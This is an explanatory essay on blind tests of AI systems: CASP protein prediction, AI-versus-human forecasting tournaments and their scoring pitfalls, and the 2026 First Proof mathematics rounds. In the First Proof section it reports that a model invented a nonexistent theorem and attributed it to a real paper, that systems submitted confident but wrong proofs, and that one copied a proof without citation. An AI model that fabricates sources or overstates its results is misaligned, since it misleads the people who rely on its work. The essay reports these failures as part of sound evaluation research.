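DeepMind hadn't yet published the full method behind AlphaFold 2 when the assessors reached their verdict. A blind test can therefore establish how well a system performs without requiring its owner to release it, which is an important advantage for testing unreleased AI models. The test couldn't explain why AlphaFold 2 worked, but the assessors didn't need an explanation to judge its accuracy.

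The programs' developers and Baker, who worked on protein design, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. UC Davis Genome Center's *CASP and the Nobel Prize-Winning Breakthrough of AlphaFold* credits the contest with a pivotal role in AlphaFold's development and validation. But Lupas and colleagues limited their "yes" to the shapes of most single proteins that fold, provided that the program could consult databases of sequences and structures. It didn't cover how a protein folds, moves or binds to other molecules.

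### Uneven targets

CASP's targets are structures that laboratories are already solving and are willing to hold back. The 2024 round had 101 targets from 56 research groups (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025, *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*). These aren't a random sample of proteins, so a median of 92 on them doesn't guarantee the same median on the proteins that a particular biologist studies. Some types are rare in the test, such as membrane proteins, which supplied only 15 of the separately scored units over the last three rounds. Programs did as well on these as on other proteins, but 15 cases are too few to show that this holds generally.

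Contamination is also possible even when the answers are secret. PDB-101's *Celebrating 55 Years of the PDB* notes that AlphaFold and similar programs learned from more than 150,000 published structures. The target protein's structure isn't among them, but a related protein's may be. In 2024, assessors found it hard to judge predictions of proteins that switch between several shapes, because similar shapes were often already in the PDB.

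The mix of targets also changes from round to round. Suppose the average score rises from 60 in one round to 70 in the next. If an unchanged older program also rises from 60 to 70, the new targets were probably easier, but if it stays at 60, the newer methods explain the rise. In 2024, scores for protein complexes (several proteins bound together) rose a little, but the targets may have been slightly easier.

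Comparing programs on the same targets avoids the problem. Kryshtafovych and colleagues' analysis of the 2024 round includes public servers running AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3. On single proteins the two had the same median score, so the medians don't show AlphaFold 3's improvement. Its average was higher because it had fewer bad failures. On seven targets, AlphaFold 2 scored more than ten points lower.

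Another difficulty is that once predictions are about as reliable as the experimental structures they are scored against, a flat score no longer shows that the methods have stopped improving. Results for single proteins hardly changed between 2022 and 2024, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues think that most had reached the limit set by experimental error. In three cases, the computed models helped an assessor suggest corrections to the experimental structures.

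### Several models for one target

Most teams use nearly all of their five submissions. In a mid-season count, CASP (2026) listed 10,724 models of protein complexes, of which teams had marked 2,321 as their first choice, a ratio of 4.6 to 1.

Scoring the best of five models shows whether a method can produce a good structure. But a biologist who doesn't know the true structure can't tell which of the five is best, so the model a team ranks first is a better guide to practical use. According to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*, two groups of entries, MULTICOM and Kiharalab, led the 2024 results for complexes when assessors counted each team's best model. Their lead shrank when only the first-ranked model counted, because they weren't much better than their rivals at identifying their own best models.

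Choosing the best model from any team makes the results look even better. For almost every target in the 2024 tests of drug-like molecules, at least one team submitted an accurate model, but most individual methods failed on a substantial number of targets. No biologist had access to a system that combined every team's successes, so the combined record isn't the success rate of any method a biologist could have used.

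A high rank doesn't always reflect a team's own method either. For the protein that Lupas and colleagues added in 2020, 12 of the 20 highest-ranked teams submitted a structure from the same public Tencent server, sometimes with small changes. CASP measured the structure's accuracy correctly, but those entries were not 12 independent successes.

### From accurate shapes to useful drugs

A drug designer usually wants to know where a small molecule attaches to a protein and how tightly it binds. Even a perfect model of the protein alone doesn't provide this information. For the 2024 round, two drug companies supplied 228 structures of proteins bound to small molecules.

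AlphaFold 3, which was included only for comparison, placed the molecules more accurately than any competing team did. Without it, readers might have taken the winning team's result for the best anyone could do. AlphaFold 3's median error was just over 1 ångström. Researchers in the field usually count an error under 2.5 ångströms as a success, but Kryshtafovych and colleagues think chemists would need accuracy of about 1 ångström when deciding which compound to make next. Only about half of AlphaFold 3's predictions met that standard.

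The targets were also relatively easy. Most were well-known drug targets with related structures in the archive, and 189 of the 228 involved a single protein, autotaxin. Kryshtafovych and colleagues cite another benchmark in which this type of method did far worse on unfamiliar complexes.

Predictions of how tightly the molecules would bind were poor. Their rank correlation with the measurements (Kendall's tau) was only 0.42. Ignoring ties, they put about 71% of pairs of compounds in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Giving teams the experimental structures didn't help, so better structure prediction alone probably wouldn't have fixed the problem.

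### New categories

The organisers responded to AlphaFold's success by setting harder problems. In 2022 they introduced trial categories for small molecules, for proteins that take several shapes, and for RNA, a chain molecule related to DNA. In 2024 they at first withheld the number of copies of each protein in a complex, since biologists often don't know it. They later revealed the numbers and gave teams about 8,000 ready-made models for many targets, which helped some weaker entrants.

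Progress in 2024 was uneven. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* calls the problem of predicting the fold of a single protein domain, a compact section of the chain, "nearly solved". The leading teams predicted only slightly more than half of the complexes to high accuracy. Antibody-target complexes were especially hard, and even the most successful approach did poorly on three of eight. Most RNA predictions were poor unless a related structure was available, and the newer AI methods did no better than traditional ones.

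According to CASP's call for targets, the RNA results contradicted public claims that AI had already solved the problem. Researchers were still announcing success too early 30 years after the first round, and a blind test could still show that their claims were premature.

### Funding and the 2026 round

CASP has relied on the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) for most of its history. NIH's grant record for the *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)* lists $638,990 for the 2023 fiscal year and an end date of 31 May 2025. *AI for scientific discovery is a social problem* cites the funding difficulties that followed as an example of how fragile such projects are when government support wavers.

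The contest survived, and its 2026 round went ahead. Its website still lists an NIH institute as its sponsor. Two years of funding at the 2023 rate would come to about $1.3 million, less than half of Binder's estimate of the computing cost of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. But that doesn't include the work of the laboratories that provide the structures, and a similar test in another field would need its own supply of unpublished answers.

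For 2026, the organisers made antibody and other immune complexes a separate category and looked for targets that AlphaFold 3 struggles with. This makes the test better at finding weaknesses, but a lower average score than in 2024 wouldn't mean that the methods had got worse. The organisers also admitted that good targets had become harder to collect.

The round ended with a conference in Rome. The Xinhua article *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026) reports that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. The team's software runs several prediction programs and selects among their answers. The article relies on information from the supercomputing centre and gives rankings, not scores. Coming first at immune complexes is an achievement, but a team could do that while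 getting many of them wrong. The centre's chief scientist also said that the models had brought practical progress in screening antibody drugs, which is a separate claim from the contest results.

General-purpose AI agents have also begun to work on proteins. After a week of striking demonstrations from AI companies and independent researchers, *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested how reliably coding agents could predict structures across a standard set of targets. The agents did reasonably well with access to databases of sequences and structures, but much worse without them. When they had to choose among their own attempts, they did barely better than chance.

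## Tests whose answers do not yet exist: forecasting tournaments

CASP works only if dozens of laboratories keep their structures secret until the teams have finished. The organisers of a forecasting tournament don't need this secrecy, because they ask about events that haven't happened. If the question is who will win an election in six months, the answer isn't in any model's training data, and nobody can leak it. The organisers also can't pick questions whose answers suit a favoured entrant, since they don't know the answers.

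However, someone who controls the outcome of a forecasting question may know the answer in advance. One question in an AI forecasting tournament in early 2026 was whether OpenAI would file to sell shares to the public before 15 March. OpenAI's executives may have known the answer, and they could have changed it. The same is true of many questions about when a company will announce an AI milestone.

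### The US intelligence tournament

From 2011 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran four large forecasting tournaments on world events. According to *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, five university teams competed to find the best way to collect and combine forecasts from crowds. One question, released in September 2011, was "Who will be inaugurated as President of Russia in 2012?"

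*Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) explains that the intelligence agencies, not the teams, chose the questions, on topics from oil prices to clashes between China and Japan. The organisers fixed the wording, the rules for deciding what each answer turned out to be and the scoring formula before anyone made a forecast. Teams could use any methods, but Mellers (2014) notes that the organisers scored them all on the same measure.

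The Good Judgment Project, a team based largely at the University of Pennsylvania, won the tournament. Its most accurate volunteers became known as superforecasters, and researchers now use them as the human standard for AI systems.

The researchers also kept the bad forecasts. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people about 199 events. In April 2017, IARPA (2017) announced the release of millions of Good Judgment forecasts from the four years. A complete record of each person's forecasts prevents anyone from posting every possible set of answers and later revealing only the correct one, which is possible with hashes.

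### The Brier score

The tournament's official measure was the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question it is (p − outcome)², where p is the forecast probability and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The last column below gives the average score for an event with a true chance of 70%.

| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Average score |
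|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance of happening gets the best expected score by reporting 70%. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but reports p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term doesn't depend on the report, and the first is zero only when p equals q, so exaggerating and hedging both make the expected score worse.

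Scoring no longer rewards honest forecasts if only first place matters. Suppose ten questions all depend on an election that either candidate is equally likely to win. An honest forecaster says 50% each time and scores 0.25. A gambler who treats one candidate's victory as certain scores either 0 or 1. The gambler's average of 0.5 is worse, but he has an even chance of beating every honest entrant. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, quote the winner of a 2022 contest who admitted to choosing answers to maximise the chance of winning. They don't know whether AI systems do this, but they warn that the top system on a crowded leaderboard may have been overconfident and lucky. They recommend testing systems over several separate periods.

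A forecaster can also look better by skipping hard questions. Suppose a tournament has 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones, and lower scores are better. Ana answers all of them and averages 0.04 on the easy questions and 0.20 on the hard ones, or 0.12 overall. Ben answers only the easy questions and averages 0.06. Ben's overall score is half of Ana's, even though Ana did better on the questions they both answered.

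Organisers have several remedies. ForecastBench, a continuously updated test of AI forecasters, requires forecasts on 95% of questions and fills in any missing forecasts at 50%, according to *The copier line*. If Ben's blanks counted as 50% forecasts, his score would rise to 0.155, worse than Ana's. The forecasting website Metaculus compares entrants on the same questions and ranks them by total rather than average points. In its spring 2026 tournament, two AI systems had averages good enough for the top five but finished 21st and 41st because they answered only 137 and 51 of the 297 questions.

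Even if every forecaster answers every question, the average score gives little weight to rare events. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 coin-toss questions and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but has no insight into the coin tosses scores 0.125. A second forecaster knows only the base rate for the rare events but does somewhat better than guessing on the coin tosses, and gets a lower, and therefore better, score of about 0.1. A government worried about rare disasters might still prefer the first forecaster.

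### AI systems against skilled forecasters

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as skilled people on live questions. The cleanest evidence comes from Metaculus, which compares a team of ten AI bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them. It also chooses the bot team by performance on questions that the professionals don't answer. If it used the shared questions to choose the team, bots that had been lucky on those questions would make the team look better than it was.

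In the table, zero means that the teams did equally well and a negative score means that the Pros did better.

| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Wilson (2026) published the latest figure on 1 December in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The gap between the teams was far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935). This doesn't prove the teams are equal, since a few dozen questions can't detect a small difference. In the spring, with 99 shared questions, the 95% interval for the gap ran from −4.87 to 2.37. The bots have clearly improved since the second quarter of 2025, when the whole interval was below −11.

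In the summer, four of the ten Pros each still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots to the team didn't help. A team of all 274 scored −12.08.

ForecastBench gives a similar but less certain result. It uses "market" questions from prediction websites and "dataset" questions that software generates from sources such as financial and conflict data. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

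Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the AI systems are competing with "a frozen human baseline". Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells human forecasts, but the institute lists the same caveat. The latest systems and the superforecasters answered different questions, so the institute adjusts their scores for its estimate of each question's difficulty. The human result on market questions rests on only 57 resolved questions, which together count as much towards the overall score as 521 dataset questions. The institute planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

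Early rankings can also mislead. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) describes four Google DeepMind models that ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard in March. By April, three had fallen below them as more questions resolved. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a respondent who pointed out that if enough systems enter, one will eventually beat the human score by chance.

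AI systems can also copy the market, which is a harder problem to fix. If a prediction website's users put an event at 30%, a system that repeats 30% will do about as well as the users without any forecasting skill. *The copier line* examined more than 400,000 forecasts on ForecastBench's market questions and found no forecaster that had demonstrably beaten the market price it was shown. Paleka and colleagues suggest giving every system the crowd's forecast and measuring only how much the system improves on it. That would be a better test of independent judgement, though someone who only wants an accurate number may not care where it came from.

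Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions. The results of both live tests are consistent with "equal." Some evidence for "beat" comes from the Metaculus Cup, an open contest. De Neufville (2026), who works with one of the AI forecasting companies, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI agents held five of the top ten places in August. But many people enter an open contest, and taking half of the top places doesn't show that AI systems would beat a team of the best human forecasters.

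### Leaks in tests on past events

*AI forecasting in 2026* points out that the papers behind earlier claims of superhuman AI forecasting used backtests. In a backtest, researchers ask a model about events that have already happened, while trying to restrict it to information from before those events. They get a score immediately instead of waiting months, but the answers already exist and can leak to the model.

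Some questions leak their answers through logic alone. Paleka and colleagues imagine a researcher in 2025 who backtests a model on a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the model can deduce that the answer is no from the current date and the fact that the test includes only settled questions. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, gave away their answers in a similar way.

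Writing questions from old news articles creates different clues to their answers. One question asked whether somebody would find a body in a bin on a particular block of a Detroit street, which nobody would have thought to ask unless it had happened.

Search engines also leak later information. Paleka and colleagues searched for Wuhan among pages from before December 2018, and the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became famous only during the Covid-19 pandemic. A page supposedly from January 2024 mentioned a Nobel Prize announced that October.

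A small leak can greatly improve a Brier score. Suppose that, without the leak, a model would give a 40% chance to an event that did happen, for a score of 0.36. If a half-remembered news story moves its forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the score improves to 0.09. Zhang and Stadie (2026) show in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that, in general, moving a forecast halfway to the truth produces three-quarters of the improvement that the full answer would.

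Researchers often check for leaks by comparing a model's scores before and after its training cutoff, the date when its training data end. Zhang and Stadie ran a version of this check on five leading models, using only questions that resolved after the models' cutoffs. Four of the five failed the check, although they couldn't have memorised any of the answers. Models have more information about the months just before their cutoff, so they forecast events close to that date better, and this looks just like leakage.

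Paleka and colleagues concede they haven't proved that fixing these faults would lower the published scores. But backtests can't establish that a system matches the best human forecasters while nobody knows how much of its score came from leaks. *ForecastBench* (2024) avoids the problem by using only questions that are still open when a system submits its forecasts.

### Forecasts about AI progress

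People can also forecast what AI itself will do, which gives a dated record of what they expected. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 superforecasters and experts on threats such as AI and nuclear war. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities these participants assigned to four AI results that later happened, three of which are scores on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

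| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. On that question the superforecasters' Brier score is (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.95 and the experts' is about 0.84, both close to the worst possible score of 1.

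A single miss doesn't show that someone forecasts badly, because about one in 43 events with a 2.3% chance should happen. Four misses in the same direction are harder to attribute to luck, but the four are related, and one burst of progress could explain them all.

The superforecasters' 2.3% shows that well-informed people in 2022 didn't expect Olympiad problems to be easy for a machine. Without that record, a sceptic could now claim that they were always going to be. Dated forecasts also constrain enthusiasts, who can't answer "not yet" once the date has passed. People can still decide afterwards that a milestone matters less than they thought, unless they write down in advance what they would conclude if it happened.

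The complete record also guards against cherry-picking the forecasts. Over the 38 questions that have resolved, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than a rule that continued the current trend. The experts look much better on the AI questions alone, but they were further off on climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, while the actual cost was $7.50.

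Individuals can keep records like this too. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) contains ten forecasts about what AI would do during the year, five at about 80% and five at about 20%. If the probabilities are right, about five of the ten should come true. One forecast, about playing Pokémon, rules out special training and limits how much the software around the model can help. It also requires the AI to play as well as "a typical ten year old", which is more open to dispute. The forecaster scored all ten in August, with a lot of help from AI models, so no independent judge settled the doubtful cases.

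A public bet adds a cost for being wrong and makes both sides agree on the wording first. Suppose a sceptic offers to pay $900 if an AI wins a gold medal by a certain date, in return for $100 if none does. The sceptic expects to profit only if the chance of a gold is below 10%, so the offer is more precise than a vague statement of doubt. Prediction websites let many people make such bets on the same terms. Paleka and colleagues mention one on Manifold, where people had been betting since May 2023 on whether AI would win at least a bronze at the Olympiad by the end of 2025. Someone who thought bronze likely and gold unlikely could have recorded both opinions before either was tested.

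### Who writes the questions, and who settles them

Question writers can favour some forecasters by their choice of topics, even though they don't control the answers. About half of an early set of 6,402 ForecastBench questions came from a single database of armed conflicts. Many were about whether the number of incidents in some region would rise, which favours a system that can process a lot of data quickly. A good score on those questions is weak evidence of skill at forecasting one-off political decisions.

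Tournaments also depend on someone correctly deciding how each question turned out. Paleka and colleagues report that the betting site Polymarket has repeatedly made mistaken or disputed decisions, and that one automated method got 1–5% of answers wrong. If 3% of answers are wrong, a perfect forecaster who always says 0% or 100% will score 0.03 instead of 0. By comparison, Good Judgment put the spring 2026 gap between superforecasters and the best AI system on market questions at about 0.02. A wrongly decided question affects everyone who answered it, so these errors may not change the ranking, but they penalise confident forecasters most.

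A question with clear terms can also fail to measure what it was meant to measure. One question in the 2022 tournament was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. The question should be easy to settle, but the answer will depend on one person's opinion as well as on what machines can do.

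The main drawback of forecasting tournaments is the wait for answers. ForecastBench's wait is tolerable, since a system appears on its main leaderboard 50 days after it enters. But 134 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament were still open when the institute reported its results in 2025, and the next group resolves in 2030. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that experts and superforecasters argued for four months without substantially changing each other's views. The early results haven't settled the argument either, because people's accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with how dangerous they thought AI would be by 2100.

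## Three rounds of First Proof: research mathematics posed blind to AI in 2026

The organisers of a forecasting tournament may wait years for the answers. Mathematicians can run a blind test much sooner because they often prove a result months before they publish it. In First Proof, they pose such results to AI systems and withhold their own proofs until the systems have finished. First Proof is the closest thing mathematics has to CASP, where laboratories hold back their structures.

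Eleven mathematicians started the project, and the organisers changed the rules considerably after the first of its three rounds.

| | February | June | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of problems | Ten unpublished results from the organisers' research | Ten unpublished results from mathematicians in various fields | As in June |
| Longest proof allowed | About 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
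| Who ran the systems | Entrants | Organisers | Organisers |
| Time limit | About a week | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Human help | Nobody checked | None after the start | None after the start |
| Grading | Informal online discussion | About 30 experts, double-blind | About 30 experts, double-blind, with negative marks |
| Problems solved | 2 by public models, about 5 by OpenAI's unreleased model | 6, 5, 5 and 1 by the four systems | 9, 7, 4, 3 and 0 by the five systems |
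| Computing cost | Not published | $117 to $4,799 per system | $36 for GPT-6 Astra, $1,888 for ProofCouncil, about $2,000 for the open-weight system |

### An open challenge in February

In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten questions that had come up in their own work. Most were lemmas, smaller results proved on the way to a larger one. The organisers posted encrypted answers and revealed them about a week later. Until then, anyone could try the questions with any AI system and full internet access. The organisers asked entrants to share complete transcripts but couldn't enforce this. They said the questions weren't yet a benchmark, because there were too few of them and there was no formal grading scheme.

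In the organisers' own tests, public models wrote confident proofs for all ten questions, but only two were correct, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. One of the two was for the ninth question, and a nearly identical proof already existed. An archived copy of Hairer's website also contained a sketch of the proof for the first question, although the models failed to fill in the gaps. The organisers had tried hard to keep their answers offline, but this doesn't protect against similar proofs by other people or archived web pages.

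OpenAI tried all ten questions with an unreleased model. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company estimated that at least five proofs were probably correct. It had originally counted a sixth, for the second question, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis.

It is impossible to say how much of this the model did by itself. OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested that it retry strategies that had looked promising, and after hearing from experts, they asked it to expand or clarify parts of some proofs. They also passed work back and forth between the model and ChatGPT, and for some problems they chose the best of a few attempts. The company conceded that the process was "not as clean as we would like". The model was still in training and improved during the week. It solved the ninth and tenth questions first, then the sixth, and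 the fourth two days after that. OpenAI later published examples of its prompts, but these only simulate the original exchanges, so an outsider can't use them to work out who contributed what.

Nobody could settle how many of the proofs were correct either, because the organisers hadn't appointed referees and entrants posted many plausible but wrong proofs for volunteers to sort through. OpenAI's "at least five" was therefore its own estimate, informed by whichever experts had looked. Still, OpenAI published its attempts at all ten questions, including the ones it thought had failed. That is more than it did for its ten results in August, though it was easier here because everyone already knew there were ten questions.

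### Tighter rules in June

For the second round, the organisers ran every system themselves. According to *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), each team submitted a program that called publicly available AI models. The organisers started it on a fresh cloud computer, gave it all ten problems in one file and collected the answers within 24 hours. Nobody could prompt the system again after it started. The organisers published the code, logs and costs, and describe the systems' autonomy as "near-guaranteed".

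They also recruited problems from other mathematicians. Each contributor supplied a complete proof, which another expert checked, and agreed not to discuss the problem with an AI system outside a controlled setting where the provider kept no data. Contributors had to promise not to take a job or consulting work with an AI company between March and September 2026, because someone working for a company might leak an answer or choose a problem that suited its model. The promise removes that conflict of interest during the test, but contributors could still hope to work for an AI company afterward.

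In preliminary tests, several AI models had failed to solve any of the ten problems, so the set was probably harder than a random selection of unpublished lemmas.

Nature reported that this was the first test to combine research-level problems, answers absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians. The referees met at Harvard for two days and saw each solution under a random animal name. Two or three of them graded each solution as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or rejected. The first two grades counted as passes. A solution with a mathematical gap passed only if the referee would trust an expert to fix the gap without checking the correction. Bad writing or missing citations could not lower a correct proof's grade below "minor revisions".

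The referees graded 39 solutions instead of 40 because errors on OpenAI's side prevented one system, ProofCouncil, from answering the sixth problem. The organisers passed 17 of the 39, or 44%, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution.

| System | Team | Passes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | ETH Zurich, Aarhus University | 6 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness | UCLA | 5 | $4,799 |
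| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 5 | $117 |
| Momus | Princeton | 1 | $1,014 |

ProofCouncil and UCLA's system were both harnesses built mainly around ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. UCLA's system solved the same number of problems as the model did on its own, at 41 times the cost. Princeton's team reported that timeouts had corrupted some of its system's work, so the system's single pass may understate what it could do.

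The failures show why the test needed specialists. On the fourth problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quickly deduced the answer from a theorem it attributed to an earlier paper by the problem's contributor. The paper contains no such theorem, and the invented one was essentially the statement the model had to prove. Abouzaid told Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact* that a main finding was "how hard it is to check these solutions".

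The grading had two weak points. The editors who made the final decisions knew which system had written each solution, although they could have judged blind, as the referees did. And UCLA's answer to the seventh problem passed even though one of its three referees had asked for major revisions. There is no sign of favouritism, and the organisers published the referees' reports so that others can check.

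The third problem, also open-ended, asked for which probabilities an inequality holds. Nobody knows the complete answer. The contributors' proof covers probabilities up to 10^−46. ProofCouncil proved the inequality for a different set of values, including 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and showed that it fails for nearly all values above 1/3. The referees judged this correct and new, so passing it was reasonable. But the question didn't specify how much of the answer would be enough to pass. Without this pass, ProofCouncil would have tied with two other systems.

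### Predictions of novelty and difficulty

Before the June test, contributors registered a short statement about how new their argument was, how it worked and how hard the problem was. Several reported how long the problem had taken them, or how long it would take a good student.

| Field of the problem | Estimate before the test | Systems that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Combinatorial topology | A few hours | 4 of 4 |
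| Computability theory | Several days | 3 of 4 |
| Metric geometry | Two weeks, at a third of working time | 0 of 4 |
| Von Neumann algebras | Two or three weeks for a strong graduate student | 0 of 4 |
| Stochastic differential equations | Four to five weeks | 1 of 4 |
| Lattice theory | Four to five months | 2 of 3 |

All four systems solved the problem that had taken humans the least time, but human solving time was otherwise a poor guide to which problems the systems could solve. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro spent $11 on an essentially flawless solution to the lattice problem, which had taken its two contributors months. According to China Science Daily's *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉* (2026), Williams, one of the organisers, suggested that the unsolved problems were further from published work in their subject and methods, though not necessarily harder.

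If the contributors had estimated the difficulty after seeing the results, they might well have called the lattice problem routine. Their earlier statement makes that hard to do. Estimates made in advance also make it harder to exaggerate a success. Richard Schwartz contributed a problem about Möbius bands that resembled one he had already solved in print. He wrote beforehand that a good graduate student who knew his earlier proof could probably solve the new one fairly quickly, but that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution unlike his own. Three systems passed, all by adapting his earlier proof. One followed it line by line in places and reused its terminology and lettering without citing it.

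ProofCouncil's solution to the stochastic problem was better evidence of originality. It used a different approach from the contributors' proof and established a stronger intermediate result. The referees could recognise this because they had the contributors' proof and a dated account of what the contributors considered new in it.

### Negative marks in October

The third round allowed longer proofs and introduced a penalty for wrong answers. According to First Proof (2026), the organisers wanted systems to leave a question blank instead of submitting a bad proof. Referees scored correctness on a scale from −1 to 1, and a blank scored zero. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1. If a system has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so it should answer only if p is above 50%.

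First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists the five systems and their models. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports how many problems each system answered correctly, which the organisers defined as a score of at least 0.5.

| System | Main model | Correct | True rates that fit the score (95% interval) |
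|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro, with several others | 9 of 10 | 60% to 98% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Used directly | 7 of 10 | 40% to 89% |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 of 10 | 17% to 69% |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Humanize | Kimi K3, an open-weight model | 0 of 10 | 0% to 28% |

Only Siege, which Anthropic supplied, left questions blank. It declined five problems and got three of the other five right. Every answer Humanize submitted contained major errors. Blank and wrong answers count the same in the headline totals, so a reader who sees only "3 of 10" doesn't learn that Siege gave just two wrong answers. That information is useful to a mathematician who would otherwise spend days checking bad proofs.

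GPT-6 Astra cost $36 for all ten problems, or about $5 per correct solution. ProofCouncil cost $1,888, or about $210 per correct solution. It solved two more problems than GPT-6 Astra, at an additional cost of about $926 each. ProofCouncil also cited earlier work better, with adequate citations in seven of its ten solutions, compared with four of ten for GPT-6 Astra.

### What a score out of ten supports

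The intervals in the table are wide because ten problems is a small sample. A system with a 40% chance of solving each problem would average 4 out of 10, with a standard deviation of √(10 × 0.4 × 0.6), or about 1.55. A score of 7 is 1.94 standard deviations above that average, just inside the conventional 95% limit of 1.96. A system with an 89% chance would average 8.9, with a standard deviation of 0.99, so a score of 7 is 1.92 standard deviations below its average. GPT-6 Astra's score of 7 is therefore consistent with any true rate from about 40% to 89%, a range called the Wilson interval. For a score of 9 out of 10, the interval runs from about 60% to 98%.

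Even these ranges assume that the ten problems are a random sample from some larger class, which they aren't, because the organisers chose them partly for balance between fields.

The two best systems faced the same problems, so comparing them problem by problem is fairer than comparing their overlapping intervals. ProofCouncil solved three problems that GPT-6 Astra missed, and GPT-6 Astra solved one that ProofCouncil missed. The other six don't help to distinguish the systems because both had the same result on each. If the systems were equally good, a split of the four remaining problems at least as uneven as 3–1 would happen 62.5% of the time, so the result is very weak evidence that ProofCouncil is better.

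The gap between GPT-6 Astra and Humanize is much harder to attribute to chance. GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems that Humanize missed, and Humanize solved none that GPT-6 Astra missed. If the two systems were equally good, a split this one-sided would have a probability of 2 × (1/2)^7, or about 1.6%.

First Proof concluded that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are much further behind in research mathematics than the four months Epoch AI had measured across general benchmarks. The referees thought Humanize's work was generally weaker than that of GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025, which would mean a lag of at least ten months. But the evidence comes from one open-weight model, Kimi K3, in one harness. Harnesses can hurt performance as well as help it, since MerLean had access to GPT-6 Astra and still solved three fewer problems than GPT-6 Astra did alone.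 According to Jiang and colleagues, the three highest-scoring systems also had web search switched on, while Siege and Humanize did not. Humanize's score of zero is good evidence that it was far behind, but it is less clear how much of the gap was due to Kimi K3. Running GPT-5.2 Pro on the same ten problems would have tested the lag more directly.

Comparisons between rounds are even weaker evidence, because the problems change. OpenAI's entry had five passes in June and seven in October. A system with a constant 60% chance of passing each problem would gain two or more passes between rounds about a quarter of the time by luck. The October problems may also have been harder, since they allowed longer proofs, in which case the scores understate the improvement. Other evidence from 2026 leaves little doubt that the models improved, but these two scores couldn't establish it by themselves.

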